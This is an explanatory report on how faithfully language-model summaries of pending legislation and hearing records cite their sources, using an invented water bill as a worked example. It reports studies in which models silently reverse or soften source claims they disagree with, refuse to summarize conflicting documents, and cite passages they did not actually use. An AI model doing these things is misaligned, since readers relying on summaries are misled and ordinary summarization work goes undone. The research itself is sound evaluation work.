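# Citation faithfulness in language model summaries of pending legislation and hearing records

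## Bills, amendments, hearing records and what makes a citation faithful

Citation faithfulness is the degree to which the passages cited in a summary support the statements they are attached to. Legislators, their staff, reporters and the public rarely read a whole bill. They rely on summaries, many of which language models now write, often with a section number or link after each sentence. These citations let readers check the summary, but they can also make busy readers feel that checking is unnecessary. Researchers have run few tests of such citations on real bills and hearings, and most of the evidence comes from other legal material and general text. How well that evidence applies to bills depends on how they differ from those texts.

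### How a bill is built

A US federal bill consists of numbered sections, each of which should hold, as nearly as possible, a single proposition. Sections are divided, in descending order, into subsections (a), paragraphs (1), subparagraphs (A), clauses (i) and subclauses (I). Drafters usually state the general rule first, followed by exceptions, special rules, definitions, the effective date and any provisions on money. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) gives this order as a starting point. The sentence that reads most like a summary therefore tends to come first, and the words that narrow it may appear many pages later.

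Some common words have fixed meanings in legislation. A definition that uses "means" is complete, while one that uses "includes" can cover things it doesn't list. "Shall" requires an action, "may" permits it, and "may not" prohibits it. But "may" can still leave an official with a duty. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an example in *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of its manual on appropriations law. A statute provided that the Secretary of Agriculture "may" let farmers defer loan payments. In 1984, an appeals court held that the Secretary had discretion over each request but could not refuse to consider requests at all. A bill takes effect on the day it is enacted unless its text provides otherwise.

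Many bills contain little freestanding law and consist mostly of instructions to strike or insert words in an existing statute. *BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019), the first dataset built for summarizing US legislation, includes an example that would amend the Endangered Species Act by inserting "with the consent of the Governor of each State" in which a listed species is present. Readers cannot tell what the governor would be consenting to without consulting the statute, because the bill does not include that text.

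Section numbers can also be ambiguous, since a bare "section 4" in a summary can refer to at least two places. *How Bills Amend Statutes* (2008), from the Congressional Research Service, gives the example of a bill whose section 102 sets out a new version of section 203 of an older act. Drafters put the new statutory text in quotation marks. Inside those marks, "this Act" and "section 5" refer to the older act, and the older act's definitions apply. After enactment, the editors of the US Code, which arranges federal law by subject, usually assign another number, so section 102 of the Family and Medical Leave Act is also section 2612 of title 29.

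When a committee reports a bill to its chamber, House and Senate rules require a comparative print that shows how the bill would change existing law, but most bills are never reported. House staff can also make their own comparisons with software described in the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). All of them can compare two versions of a bill, and a little over 400 can use the tools that show a bill's effect on current law. The suite serves congressional staff, so a member of the public who reads a strike-and-insert bill has to find the old statute and make the edits by hand.

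A summary of a pending bill may also need to cite its amendments. In the French parliament, an amendment has an operative part, the *dispositif*, and a statement of reasons, the *exposé sommaire*. *LaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier et al., 2024) labels both parts on an example from the 2024 finance bill. That amendment would have raised three amounts in the rules for a tax-free commuting allowance, the largest from €800 to €1,000. Its statement of reasons adds that the state could pay half of the allowance, but the operative part doesn't provide for this. A summary that listed the state's payment as a provision would cite the right amendment but mistake part of its reasons for its operative text.

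### Successive versions

A bill keeps the same number as its text changes. *Congressional Bills*, a guide from the Government Publishing Office (GPO), lists more than fifty types of bill version. The main ones are the bill as introduced, as reported by a committee, as passed by one chamber ("engrossed") and as passed by both in identical form ("enrolled"). Between these stages, a chamber may adopt an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces everything after the enacting clause with text that may be "somewhat, substantially, or entirely different".

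The University of Houston System's *Versions of Bills*, written for staff who prepare impact statements on Texas legislation, warns that an analysis of an outdated version of a bill "could be totally useless". In the US House, if the text up for consideration differs from the text that the committee reported, the House must first post a document marking the differences, according to the rule reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*.

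### Authorizing money and appropriating it

A bill can order an agency to do something without giving it any money. Ordinarily, an authorization sets up a program and defines what the agency may or must do, and a separate appropriation lets the agency spend money on it. Many authorizations also contain an "authorization of appropriations", which GAO's *Federal Budget* (2025) defines as legislation that authorizes the enactment of appropriations for specific programs. This provision permits a later funding decision but does not itself provide money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that Congress may then fund the program at a lower level or not at all, even where the authorizing text reads "not less than" a certain sum. The agency's legal duty remains even if it has no money to carry it out.

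Summaries can easily misreport authorized spending as money provided. The sample bill that Kornilova and Eidelman annotate would authorize $10 million a year for teacher-led school projects from 2017 through 2021. The summary "The bill provides $50 million" would have the correct total, but the bill would only permit that spending.

A qualifying phrase can determine whether the government owes money under a statute, as a case from South Carolina shows. In 2002 Congress directed the Department of Energy to pay the state $1 million a day, up to $100 million a year, if the department missed its deadlines for dealing with surplus plutonium stored there. The money was to come "from funds available to the Secretary". In 2005 Congress changed the provision at issue to read that the Secretary "shall, subject to the availability of appropriations, pay". The department missed its deadline and paid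 nothing for 2016 and 2017, and the state sued for $200 million. Chief Judge Sweeney (2019), in *State of South Carolina v. USA*, ruled for the government because Congress had appropriated no money for the payments. Both versions of the statute contain "shall", "pay" and the figure of $1 million a day, so a reader who saw only those words would have wrongly concluded that the government owed the $200 million.

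### What a hearing record holds

A committee hearing record contains several kinds of text. A witness usually submits a prepared statement and then delivers a shorter oral one. Members make statements and question the witness. The printed record may also include letters and reports from people who never appeared, and written answers to questions that members sent afterwards. These texts differ in who is speaking and whether anyone could challenge the speaker. For example, a member's question may contain a premise that the witness rejects, and an advocacy group's letter is part of the record but isn't testimony.

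The official version can take a long time to appear, and some proceedings have none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* (2025), GPO publishes the hearings that committees make available to it, while a subscription service sells unofficial transcripts of selected hearings. Subcommittees often debate and amend bills at length without a widely available transcript. Floor debates appear in the daily edition of the *Congressional Record* and then, years later, in a bound edition with new page numbers and text that may have been edited. A page citation that is correct for the daily edition can therefore be wrong for the bound one, and a verbatim quotation may no longer match.

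### Official summaries and machine-written ones

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan body within the Library of Congress, writes the official summaries of US federal bills. An analyst interviewed by the Library of Congress (2022) described the task as being guided by the bill's text while writing for a wide public. An archived page from THOMAS, the Library's predecessor to Congress.gov, describes the traditional sequence: an abstract of no more than about 250 words when a bill is introduced, a fuller digest once a committee reports it or a chamber passes it, and another after each major action.

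The text of a House bill usually appears a day or two after introduction, and later when the bill is very large or many arrive together (Library of Congress, 2021). Legis1 (2026), a trade publication, reported in June that members had introduced more than 15,000 bills in the current Congress and that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) had a significant backlog of summaries. CRS is developing its own language model to help. Because of the backlog, a bill may have no summary during the weeks when people most want one, although Kornilova and Eidelman wrote in 2019 that every federal bill came with a CRS summary. They added that most state and local legislatures have no comparable summaries.

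A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, one short piece at a time. When asked to summarize a bill, it composes new sentences, and nothing in that process by itself ties a sentence to a particular line of the source. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a document collection and the model then writes an answer from the passages found. To make the search possible, the system cuts each document into short pieces called chunks. A rule in a bill, the definition it depends on and its effective date can end up in three different chunks, and the model may receive only one of them.

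### An invented bill

The following bill and the Rural Water Act it would amend are invented. The bill is short enough to check by eye and contains most of the features described above.

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Existing law: Rural Water Act, section 12(c) | "The Administrator may decide an application from a small system within 90 days." |
| Rural Water bill, section 2 | "In this Act and in section 12(c) of the Rural Water Act, the term 'small system' means a water system serving fewer than 3,300 people." |
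| Rural Water bill, section 4 | "Section 12(c) of the Rural Water Act is amended by striking 'may' and inserting 'shall', and by striking '90 days' and inserting '30 days'." |
| Rural Water bill, section 9 | "The amendments made by section 4 take effect on 1 October 2027, subject to the availability of appropriations." |

A summary is faithful if everything in it is stated in the source document or follows from it, even if the document is wrong. It is factual if what it says is true. A summary can therefore be factual but unfaithful. For example, a summary of the Rural Water bill might add that small systems often wait more than a year for a decision. That may be true, but the sentence is unfaithful because the claim isn't in the bill. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of model-written summaries, gives a starker example: if the source passage states that water smells, a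 summary calling water odorless is factual but unfaithful. Readers of a bill summary usually need faithfulness first, since members vote on the text, including any mistakes in it.

Support is a narrower notion that concerns one claim and the passage cited for it. A passage supports a claim if a careful reader, seeing the passage in context, would agree that it states the claim. A faithful sentence can have a citation that fails this test. For example, "A small system is one serving fewer than 3,300 people [section 4]" reports the bill's definition accurately, but section 4 does not contain that definition. Researchers measure support with two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by the passages cited for them, and citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their statement.

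Misattribution means assigning a statement to the wrong speaker, section, bill or version. A summary does this if it places the 30-day limit in "section 12(c) of the bill", because the bill has no section 12, or if it credits a witness with the premise of a member's question. Omission means leaving out a provision, condition or speaker in a way that changes what the reader will believe. Most of what a summary leaves out does no harm, but leaving out section 9 would lead a reader to expect the new deadline to apply on enactment.

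All of these definitions depend on the judgment of careful readers, who can disagree. Bao and colleagues had eleven annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, mark unfaithful passages in summaries. Working alone in the first round, they sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only for summaries that were clearly sound or clearly faulty. It was 0.58 when a "questionable" category was included. The source passages were short general texts, mostly under 400 words, and bills, with their cross-references, are unlikely to be easier to judge.

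A summarizing system might produce the claim, "The bill requires an answer to every application within 30 days [section 4]." This citation would pass a quick check because the bill has a section 4, and that section is on topic. It shortens the deadline and contains both "shall" and "30 days."

The word "every" makes the claim too broad. Section 4 is only an editing instruction and does not specify whose applications it covers. That depends on section 12(c) of the existing Act, which is limited to small systems, and section 2 of the bill, which sets the limit at 3,300 people. A town of 5,000 would get nothing from this bill, but its water manager could reasonably conclude the opposite from the summary. "Requires" is also too strong, because under section 9 no new duty applies before 1 October 2027, and after that the duty depends on money that Congress may never appropriate.

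A supported version is longer: "From 1 October 2027, and subject to available appropriations, the Administrator would have to decide applications from water systems serving fewer than 3,300 people within 30 days [bill, sections 2, 4 and 9; Rural Water Act, section 12(c)]." It needs four citations instead of the original's one, including one to a document outside the bill.

Citations fail in several ways, which differ in how much a reader must look up to notice the fault:

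1. No such passage. The summary cites section 14, and the bill ends at section 9.
2. Wrong passage. The 30-day limit has a citation to section 2, which exists but only defines a small system.
3. Partial support. Section 4 bears out "within 30 days" and does not bear out "every application".
4. Support that another section removes. "On enactment, the Administrator must decide small systems' applications within 30 days [section 4]" holds up against section 4 and the Act it amends, until the reader reaches section 9.
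5. Right passage, wrong version. Suppose a committee substitute changes the 30 days in section 4 to 60. A summary of the introduced bill still quotes its section 4 accurately, and a reader who follows the link to the introduced text will find the words exactly as quoted.

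## How a system produces a summary with citations, and where each step fails

Suppose the water manager of a town of 5,000 people asks a research tool, "How many days would the Rural Water bill give the Administrator to answer our town's application?" The bill sets no deadline for a town of that size, because section 2 limits the deadline to systems serving fewer than 3,300 people. A tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers in six steps: it obtains the bill's text, cuts the text into chunks, searches the chunks, ranks the results, writes an answer and attaches citations. Each step works only with what the previous one produced, so an early mistake usually reaches the reader.

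### Obtaining the text

This step starts from a bill's name or number and should produce clean text labeled with its version and date. For US federal bills, the usual source is Congress.gov. *No Longer Scraping By*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter report on a House hearing, describes how, on June 16, 2026, traffic from AI bots grew so heavy that the site began to crash, and the Library of Congress added a check that visitors are human. Traffic then fell by 98%. Programs still have official routes to the text. The Library has offered a data interface since 2022, and GPO announced a server for AI tools in late 2025. But a tool that only reads web pages may now be blocked, and would presumably fall back on a saved copy, a press release or a news story.

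A saved copy of a bill may predate a committee's changes. Congress may also fold the bill into another one, and First Branch Forecast notes that the original then "essentially disappears" from the view of someone tracking it on Congress.gov. A tool that tracks only the old bill number would keep summarizing the original text after it had stopped advancing as a separate bill.

Hearing transcripts are harder to obtain because the official ones take a long time to appear. The newsletter's writer ran a recording of the hearing through a paid transcription service. Charlie Amiot, a government information researcher, found that her tool would not transcribe the full video, so she transcribed nine clips from the committee's YouTube channel. The majority's staff had made the clips, all of which showed questions from the chair. Amiot watched the whole hearing to hear the senior minority member. A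 system working only from her nine transcripts would have left that member out, even though every sentence of its summary could have matched its source.

Converting a document to plain text can also destroy meaning. Marked-up bills often show deleted words struck through and new words in italics, and this formatting is lost in plain text. A marked-up copy of section 12(c) would come out as "The Administrator may shall decide an application from a small system within 90 days 30 days", and the model would have to infer which words remain in the bill. This risk follows from how text extraction works, but how often it occurs in real bills is unknown. Scanned pages cause a more obvious failure. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to a citation feature for its Claude models, the feature cannot cite a scanned PDF without extractable text.

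### Cutting the text into chunks

The system next cuts the text into chunks and stores each with a label. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026), which compared several methods on Germany's civil code, found that fixed-size chunks routinely separate conditions from their consequences. Cutting by section or subsection most often put the right provision among the first ten search results, though these methods probably benefited from the test's answer key being organized by section.

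Splitting by section also suits the Rural Water bill, but it separates each section from the rest of the bill, so the chunk for section 4 mentions neither small systems nor an effective date. According to *StrucChunk* (2026), ordinary chunking discards a provision's place in the hierarchy, the headings above it and the identity of the provisions it refers to. None of the methods in *Chunking German Legal Code* resolved cross-references.

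A lost definition can change who a bill appears to cover. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* gives the example of a bill that defines "state" as one of the 50 states, which can shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal program. The chunk that creates the program might say only "each State", and a summary written from it could lead officials in Washington to think they qualify.

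### Searching

The search takes the question and the chunks and returns a list of scored chunks. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, gives a chunk points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more points, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long chunks lose some of their score. Search by meaning uses a trained model to turn the question and every chunk into lists of numbers. To score a chunk, it multiplies the chunk's list by the question's list entry by entry and adds up the products, so texts with similar meanings should score highly even if their wording differs.

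The water manager's question shows how keyword search misses the limits on a rule. The table leaves out very common words such as "the" and "to".

| Passage | Words it shares with the question | What it contributes to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bill, section 4 | Rural, Water, days | The new deadline |
| Bill, section 2 | Rural, Water | The limit of 3,300 people |
| Bill, section 9 | none | The effective date and the condition about money |
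| Existing Act, section 12(c) | Administrator, application, days | Whose applications the rule covers |

Section 4 scores highest of the bill's sections. Section 9 scores almost zero, although it determines whether the deadline ever applies. A search by meaning might link "take effect" to time, but nothing in section 9 concerns applications or water.

Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) tested this kind of failure on real statutes in *CRAwLeR*, a thesis from the IT University of Copenhagen. They wrote questions about Danish and Polish law that require following a cross-reference. One asks whose costs are reimbursed if a police officer fails to finish training through the officer's own fault. The answer is in a provision about costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", and only paragraph 4(1) mentions fault. The best setup, which used a language model to add a short explanation of context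 to each chunk before the search, put the right passage among the first ten for only 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. The researchers kept only questions on which a search without context had failed, so results should be better on ordinary questions. They also checked a sample of the questions and found that about a fifth were flawed.

A system can follow the references itself. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), an entry in a contest on Japanese bar exam questions, did this with simple pattern matching. Whenever its search found an article that cited another, the system added the cited article, which typically raised the number of candidates from 10 to between 11 and 17. This brought in relevant articles that shared no wording with the question.

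That method would find only some of the relevant provisions in the Rural Water bill. Section 4 refers to section 12(c) of the existing Act, so the system would retrieve that section. But it would miss sections 2 and 9, which refer to section 12(c) and to section 4 but are not mentioned in section 4. To find them, the system would also have to search for every provision that refers to the one it found. Legislation often has this structure because exceptions tend to refer back to the rule they limit.

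The system can fetch section 12(c) only if the collection includes the existing statute, and a database of pending bills may not include it. The Next Web reports that the House's software for showing how a bill changes current law returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. An ordinary search for the five best chunks has no equivalent error and returns five chunks however poorly they match.

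### Finding the wrong version

Search also fails on successive versions of a provision, because they look almost identical. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, studied this in French tax law, where the standard rate of corporate income tax fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022 while the article number stayed the same. They collected 32,436 versions of articles and tested eleven models on 209 questions about the law on a particular date.

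From memory alone, the models averaged 3.0%. They averaged 2.7% with a search over the current text and 98.3% with a search over all versions, filtered by date. The first two figures are low largely because the researchers had dropped every question that any of the models could answer from memory, and the current text did not contain the answer to all but one of the remaining questions. Most questions also named the article. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models can use the right version once the system selects it by date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found a similar result with questions on German statutes, where accuracy dropped substantially when the system stopped filtering by date.

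Both studies used enacted law, so applying their findings to bills is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If a collection holds the introduced Rural Water bill and a committee substitute with a 60-day deadline, the two copies of section 4 differ by a single number. Their search scores would be nearly equal, and the system could easily pick the superseded text. A bill also has no period of validity to filter by, so the system has to identify the current version from the label it stored when it first obtained the text.

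### Ranking and writing

Search has to be fast, so many systems follow it with a slower step that compares the question with each candidate more closely and reorders the list. Only the top few chunks go to the model. In tests on Chinese commercial law, *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that reranking, together with chunks that followed the articles of each law, significantly improved results. It also found that irrelevant passages among the results could lead a model to cite the wrong provision. Passing on more chunks can therefore increase the risk of a wrong citation, but a short list is more likely to leave out a provision like section 9, which looks irrelevant to the question.

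The model then writes. Sunil and colleagues express its dependence on the search in one formula:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d \in D} P(y \mid x, d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *D* is the set of passages found. The probability of an answer is the sum of its probabilities given each passage, weighted by the passage's search score. A section outside *D* adds nothing to this sum. Many systems put all the passages into one prompt instead of summing separate probabilities, but that prompt also lacks any section the search missed.

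If the water manager's tool finds section 4 but misses sections 2 and 9, it may well answer, "The bill would require the Administrator to answer your town's application within 30 days [section 4]." That is wrong for this town, and it omits the start date and the condition about money. Yet the citation is real and relevant, and the answer expresses no doubt, because nothing in section 4 indicates that anything is missing. A careful model might point out that section 4 only edits another provision, which is not in its input, but nothing in the retrieval step prompts it to do so.

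The share of errors caused by failed retrieval is uncertain. *StrucChunk*, citing earlier work, puts it at roughly 40 to 50% in commercial legal research tools. If that is right, about half of the errors occur even when retrieval succeeds.

### Misreporting text that the model has

A model can get a provision wrong even when it has the full text, and long inputs are one cause. In their review of earlier research, Jalocha and Michelsen list two persistent problems: models lose information from the middle of a long input, and their output can get worse as the input grows. In a long bill, the exceptions and special rules usually fall in the middle, where a model is likely to miss them.

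Models also widen claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that models summarizing scientific papers turned findings about the people studied into statements about people in general. A model summarizing legislation might similarly turn "an application from a small system" into "every application", but this is only an inference, since scientific findings and statutory rules are limited in scope in different ways.

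A third cause is a conflict between the source and what the model already treats as true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models silently change claims they treat as false. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. Both documents in a pair used the same template, which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. One document made a claim that models treat as true, and the other made a claim that conflicts with it. The researchers had 22 model versions from eight families summarize every document, and used a model judge to decide whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary that reported the claim and added a separate, open disclaimer also counted as faithful.

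The main measure was the share of faithful summaries for the accepted claims minus the share for the conflicting ones. With a plain instruction to summarize, every model was more faithful to the accepted claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported only 66.7% of the conflicting claims as written. The smaller Llama 3.1 model had a gap of 7.2 points, and the larger one had a gap of 26.1. Asking the larger Llama model to reason step by step before summarizing widened its gap to 40.7 points.

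The models failed in different ways, some much easier to notice than others. On the safety-related documents, which covered topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting versions and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. At an earlier stage of training, before developers adjusted it with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the same model reversed only 6.2%.

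An instruction to be faithful raised the median score across fifteen models by 8.8 points but made five of them worse. Claude Sonnet's gap still reached 45.4 points when it was asked for a near-verbatim copy of the document's conclusion. In a test on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared, and models mostly softened the claims instead.

Zahraei and colleagues did not test legislation, but the same effect may occur with a pending bill, because a model learns existing law in training and the bill proposes to change it. If section 12(c) were a famous provision, a model might have encountered "90 days" thousands of times in training and could write it in a summary of a bill that specifies 30.

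The results also suggest that this risk is limited. When the researchers asked questions about the documents instead of requesting summaries, the average gap for open models was 30.6 points on safety topics, 9.5 on plain facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on history, politics and unsettled science. Bills mostly resemble the last two groups. A bill that would change 90 days to 30 is also consistent with the current figure being 90, so a model can accept both. The risk is probably greatest for well-known figures, such as a headline tax rate, and for bills on subjects that developers have trained models to treat cautiously, such as vaccines.

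### Three ways to attach a citation

The last step connects statements in the summary to source passages. In one approach, the model writes the citations itself, generating "[section 4]" after a sentence just as it generates any other words. In another, a separate step looks for a passage that matches each claim after the text is finished. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that 58% of methods that use outside evidence retrieve it before writing and 18% afterwards.

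Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with adding citations afterward. They used four general and scientific datasets and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for nearly every method. After-the-fact citation generally covered more of the passages in the answer key. On one question-answering dataset, the more elaborate after-the-fact method included 75% of them, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. Human reviewers found every claim supported in 78% of the after-the-fact answers and 69% of the others. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected passages, while after-the-fact citation scored 75% and 74% respectively. Reviewers also found citations that were invented or from outside the collection in roughly two fifths of both kinds of answer.

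In the third approach, the system stores each passage's position and uses it to insert the passage. Anthropic describes a feature that cuts a plain-text document into sentences and records where each begins and ends. The model outputs a position, and software copies the words at that position into the citation. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes ParliamentRAG, a system for Italian parliamentary debates that also stores character positions so that it can copy quotations from the official transcript.

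This rules out an invented section 14 or a garbled quotation. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents, wording that the guide's November text no longer includes. A valid pointer shows only that the passage exists. The model still chooses which passage to cite, and it can cite section 4 for a claim that needs section 2. Citations to PDFs give page numbers, and one page of a bill can hold several sections. If a developer supplies each section as a separate block, the citation points to that block.

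### Citing a passage that the model did not use

A citation can support a claim that came from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model can answer "Berlin" from memory, then find a document that agrees and cite it. Anyone who checks the citation will find that it supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document also helped to produce the statement, so a citation attached after the fact always fails. Whether a summary is faithful to its source is a separate question.

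The researchers suspected that citations written along with the answer often fail too, and tested this with Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. They then took a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to another passage and asked again. When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was random.

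Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a comparison in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, even though the Ledger article was still there.

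The researchers found a lower rate than Wallat and colleagues had. Citations moved to a previously uncited passage for 9 to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web passages. Among passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, 79 to 90% still had a citation after the planting, but this count overstates the problem because all of them had one before it. When the researchers counted only citations for the statement in question, the rate was 11 to 20%. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so their results don't establish how common the problem is.

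Another explanation is that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the cartoon summary once the words are in it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check cases by hand to see which explanation fits better.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. Each question asked for a single fact, and the model is small.

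If larger models match names in the same way, names would be a poor guide to the right section of a bill, because the same official and the same act appear in section after section. The Rural Water bill could lead to a worse error. Suppose a model reproduces the old law from its training data and writes, "The Administrator has 90 days to decide." A second step then searches for "90 days" and finds section 4, where those words appear only because the bill strikes them out. A reader who glances at the citation will see the number there and may not notice that the claim is wrong.

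### Giving the model the whole bill

Many bills are short enough to give to a model whole, which removes some of these failures. For the Rural Water bill, the input would include sections 2, 4 and 9, so no search could miss the definition or the effective date. The model would then have the information it needs to tell the water manager that the town is too large.

Other failures would remain even if the model read the whole bill. The bill does not include section 12(c) of the existing Act, so the model would have to find or guess the text that section 4 edits. If the system retrieved the introduced version, the model would read a complete but outdated bill. The model could also overlook the middle of a long text or cite the wrong section. The models that Zahraei and colleagues tested made silent changes even though they had the full text of documents short enough to fit on a single page.

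Answering some questions also requires more text than a model can take in at once. To find every pending bill that would amend the Rural Water Act, a system has to search thousands of bills before the model reads any of them. Jalocha and Michelsen add that reading everything costs more than retrieving a few passages, and that real collections can be far larger than the largest inputs models accept.

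## How support for a citation is measured

To measure support, a grader compares a statement with the passages cited for it and judges whether they support it. In the early studies the graders were people. From 2023 researchers used models for much of the grading, first entailment models, which classify whether one text follows from another, and then model judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. This made large tests affordable, but it also means that the grader's mistakes affect the published scores. Researchers have mostly checked these graders on news, encyclopedia articles and web pages, and sometimes on legal texts, but rarely on bills.

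### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out the standard that much later work follows. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is the statement. The reader must interpret s in context. For example, nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which year the sentence refers to. In a bill summary, phrases such as "the deadline" or "this section" also need context before a reader can check them.

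Annotators apply the test in two stages. They first read the summary without the source and say whether they can understand all of it, because readers who can see the source tend to forgive gaps in the summary. They then read the source and decide whether it supports everything in the summary. A summary fails if it is worded misleadingly, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. For example, a summary of the Rural Water bill would fail if it replaced the bill's "shall" with "may".

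Nine trained, full-time annotators applied the test to summaries of news articles. Any two of them agreed 89% of the time on whether the article supported the summary. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on legislation is likely to be lower, because annotators could flag and skip sources that took expert knowledge to understand, as many bills would.

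### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this test into citation recall, which scores statements, and citation precision, which scores citations. They put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations, and 34 annotators checked the results. For recall, the researchers counted every statement about the outside world, however obvious, as needing a citation. For precision, they used this formula:

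$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of citations and *T<sub>fs</sub>* is the number that fully support their statement. *T<sub>ps</sub>* is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. If these were not counted, a system would score lower for combining two sources, which summaries of bills often have to do.

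On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai. These figures are out of date, since they describe four engines as they were in February and March 2023. Engines with more precise citations tended to get lower ratings for usefulness, a finding that may have lasted better. The correlation was −0.96, though it rests on only four engines. The researchers suggest this happened because some engines copied sentences from web pages. Copied sentences nearly always match their source, but they often don't answer the question. If that is right, a legislator's satisfaction with a summary is poor evidence that its citations support its claims.

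Annotators needed about four minutes for each answer with citations, so the audit probably took a few hundred hours. Few teams could repeat such an audit every time they changed a system.

### Automatic scoring with ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the annotators with an entailment model. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions, and systems answer them from 100-word passages of Wikipedia and other web pages. The entailment model, written φ below, outputs 1 if a passage entails a statement and 0 if it doesn't. For a summary with *n* statements, where statement *s<sub>i</sub>* cites the set of passages *C<sub>i</sub>*,

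$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(C_i, s_i)$$

The program joins all the passages in *C<sub>i</sub>* into one text before it runs the entailment model. A statement with no citation scores 0.

For precision, the program drops one citation at a time to find out whether the statement needed it. A citation *c* is superfluous if it can't support the statement alone and the remaining citations can support the statement without it:

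$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation counts toward precision if its statement has full support and the citation is not superfluous. Precision is the share of the summary's citations that count.

Suppose a system writes this five-sentence summary of the Rural Water bill:

| Sentence | Citations | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
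| The bill defines a small system as a water system serving fewer than 3,300 people. | section 2 | yes | 1 |
| It would replace "may" with "shall" in section 12(c) of the Rural Water Act. | section 4 | yes | 1 |
| It would replace "90 days" with "30 days" in the same provision. | section 4, section 2 | yes | 1 |
| These amendments would take effect on 1 October 2027, subject to the availability of appropriations. | section 9 | yes | 1 |
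| The Administrator would have to answer every application within 30 days. | section 4 | no | 0 |

Four of the five sentences are fully supported, so recall is 4/5 = 0.80. The third sentence cites sections 2 and 4. Section 2 mentions section 12(c) but not the deadline, and section 4 supports the sentence on its own, so the citation to section 2 is superfluous. The citation in the last sentence fails because section 4 doesn't support "every application". The other four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6 = 0.67.

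The program's judgments matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the entailment model cannot detect partial support. On ELI5, a set of questions from an internet forum, even the best systems of 2023 left about half of their statements without complete support.

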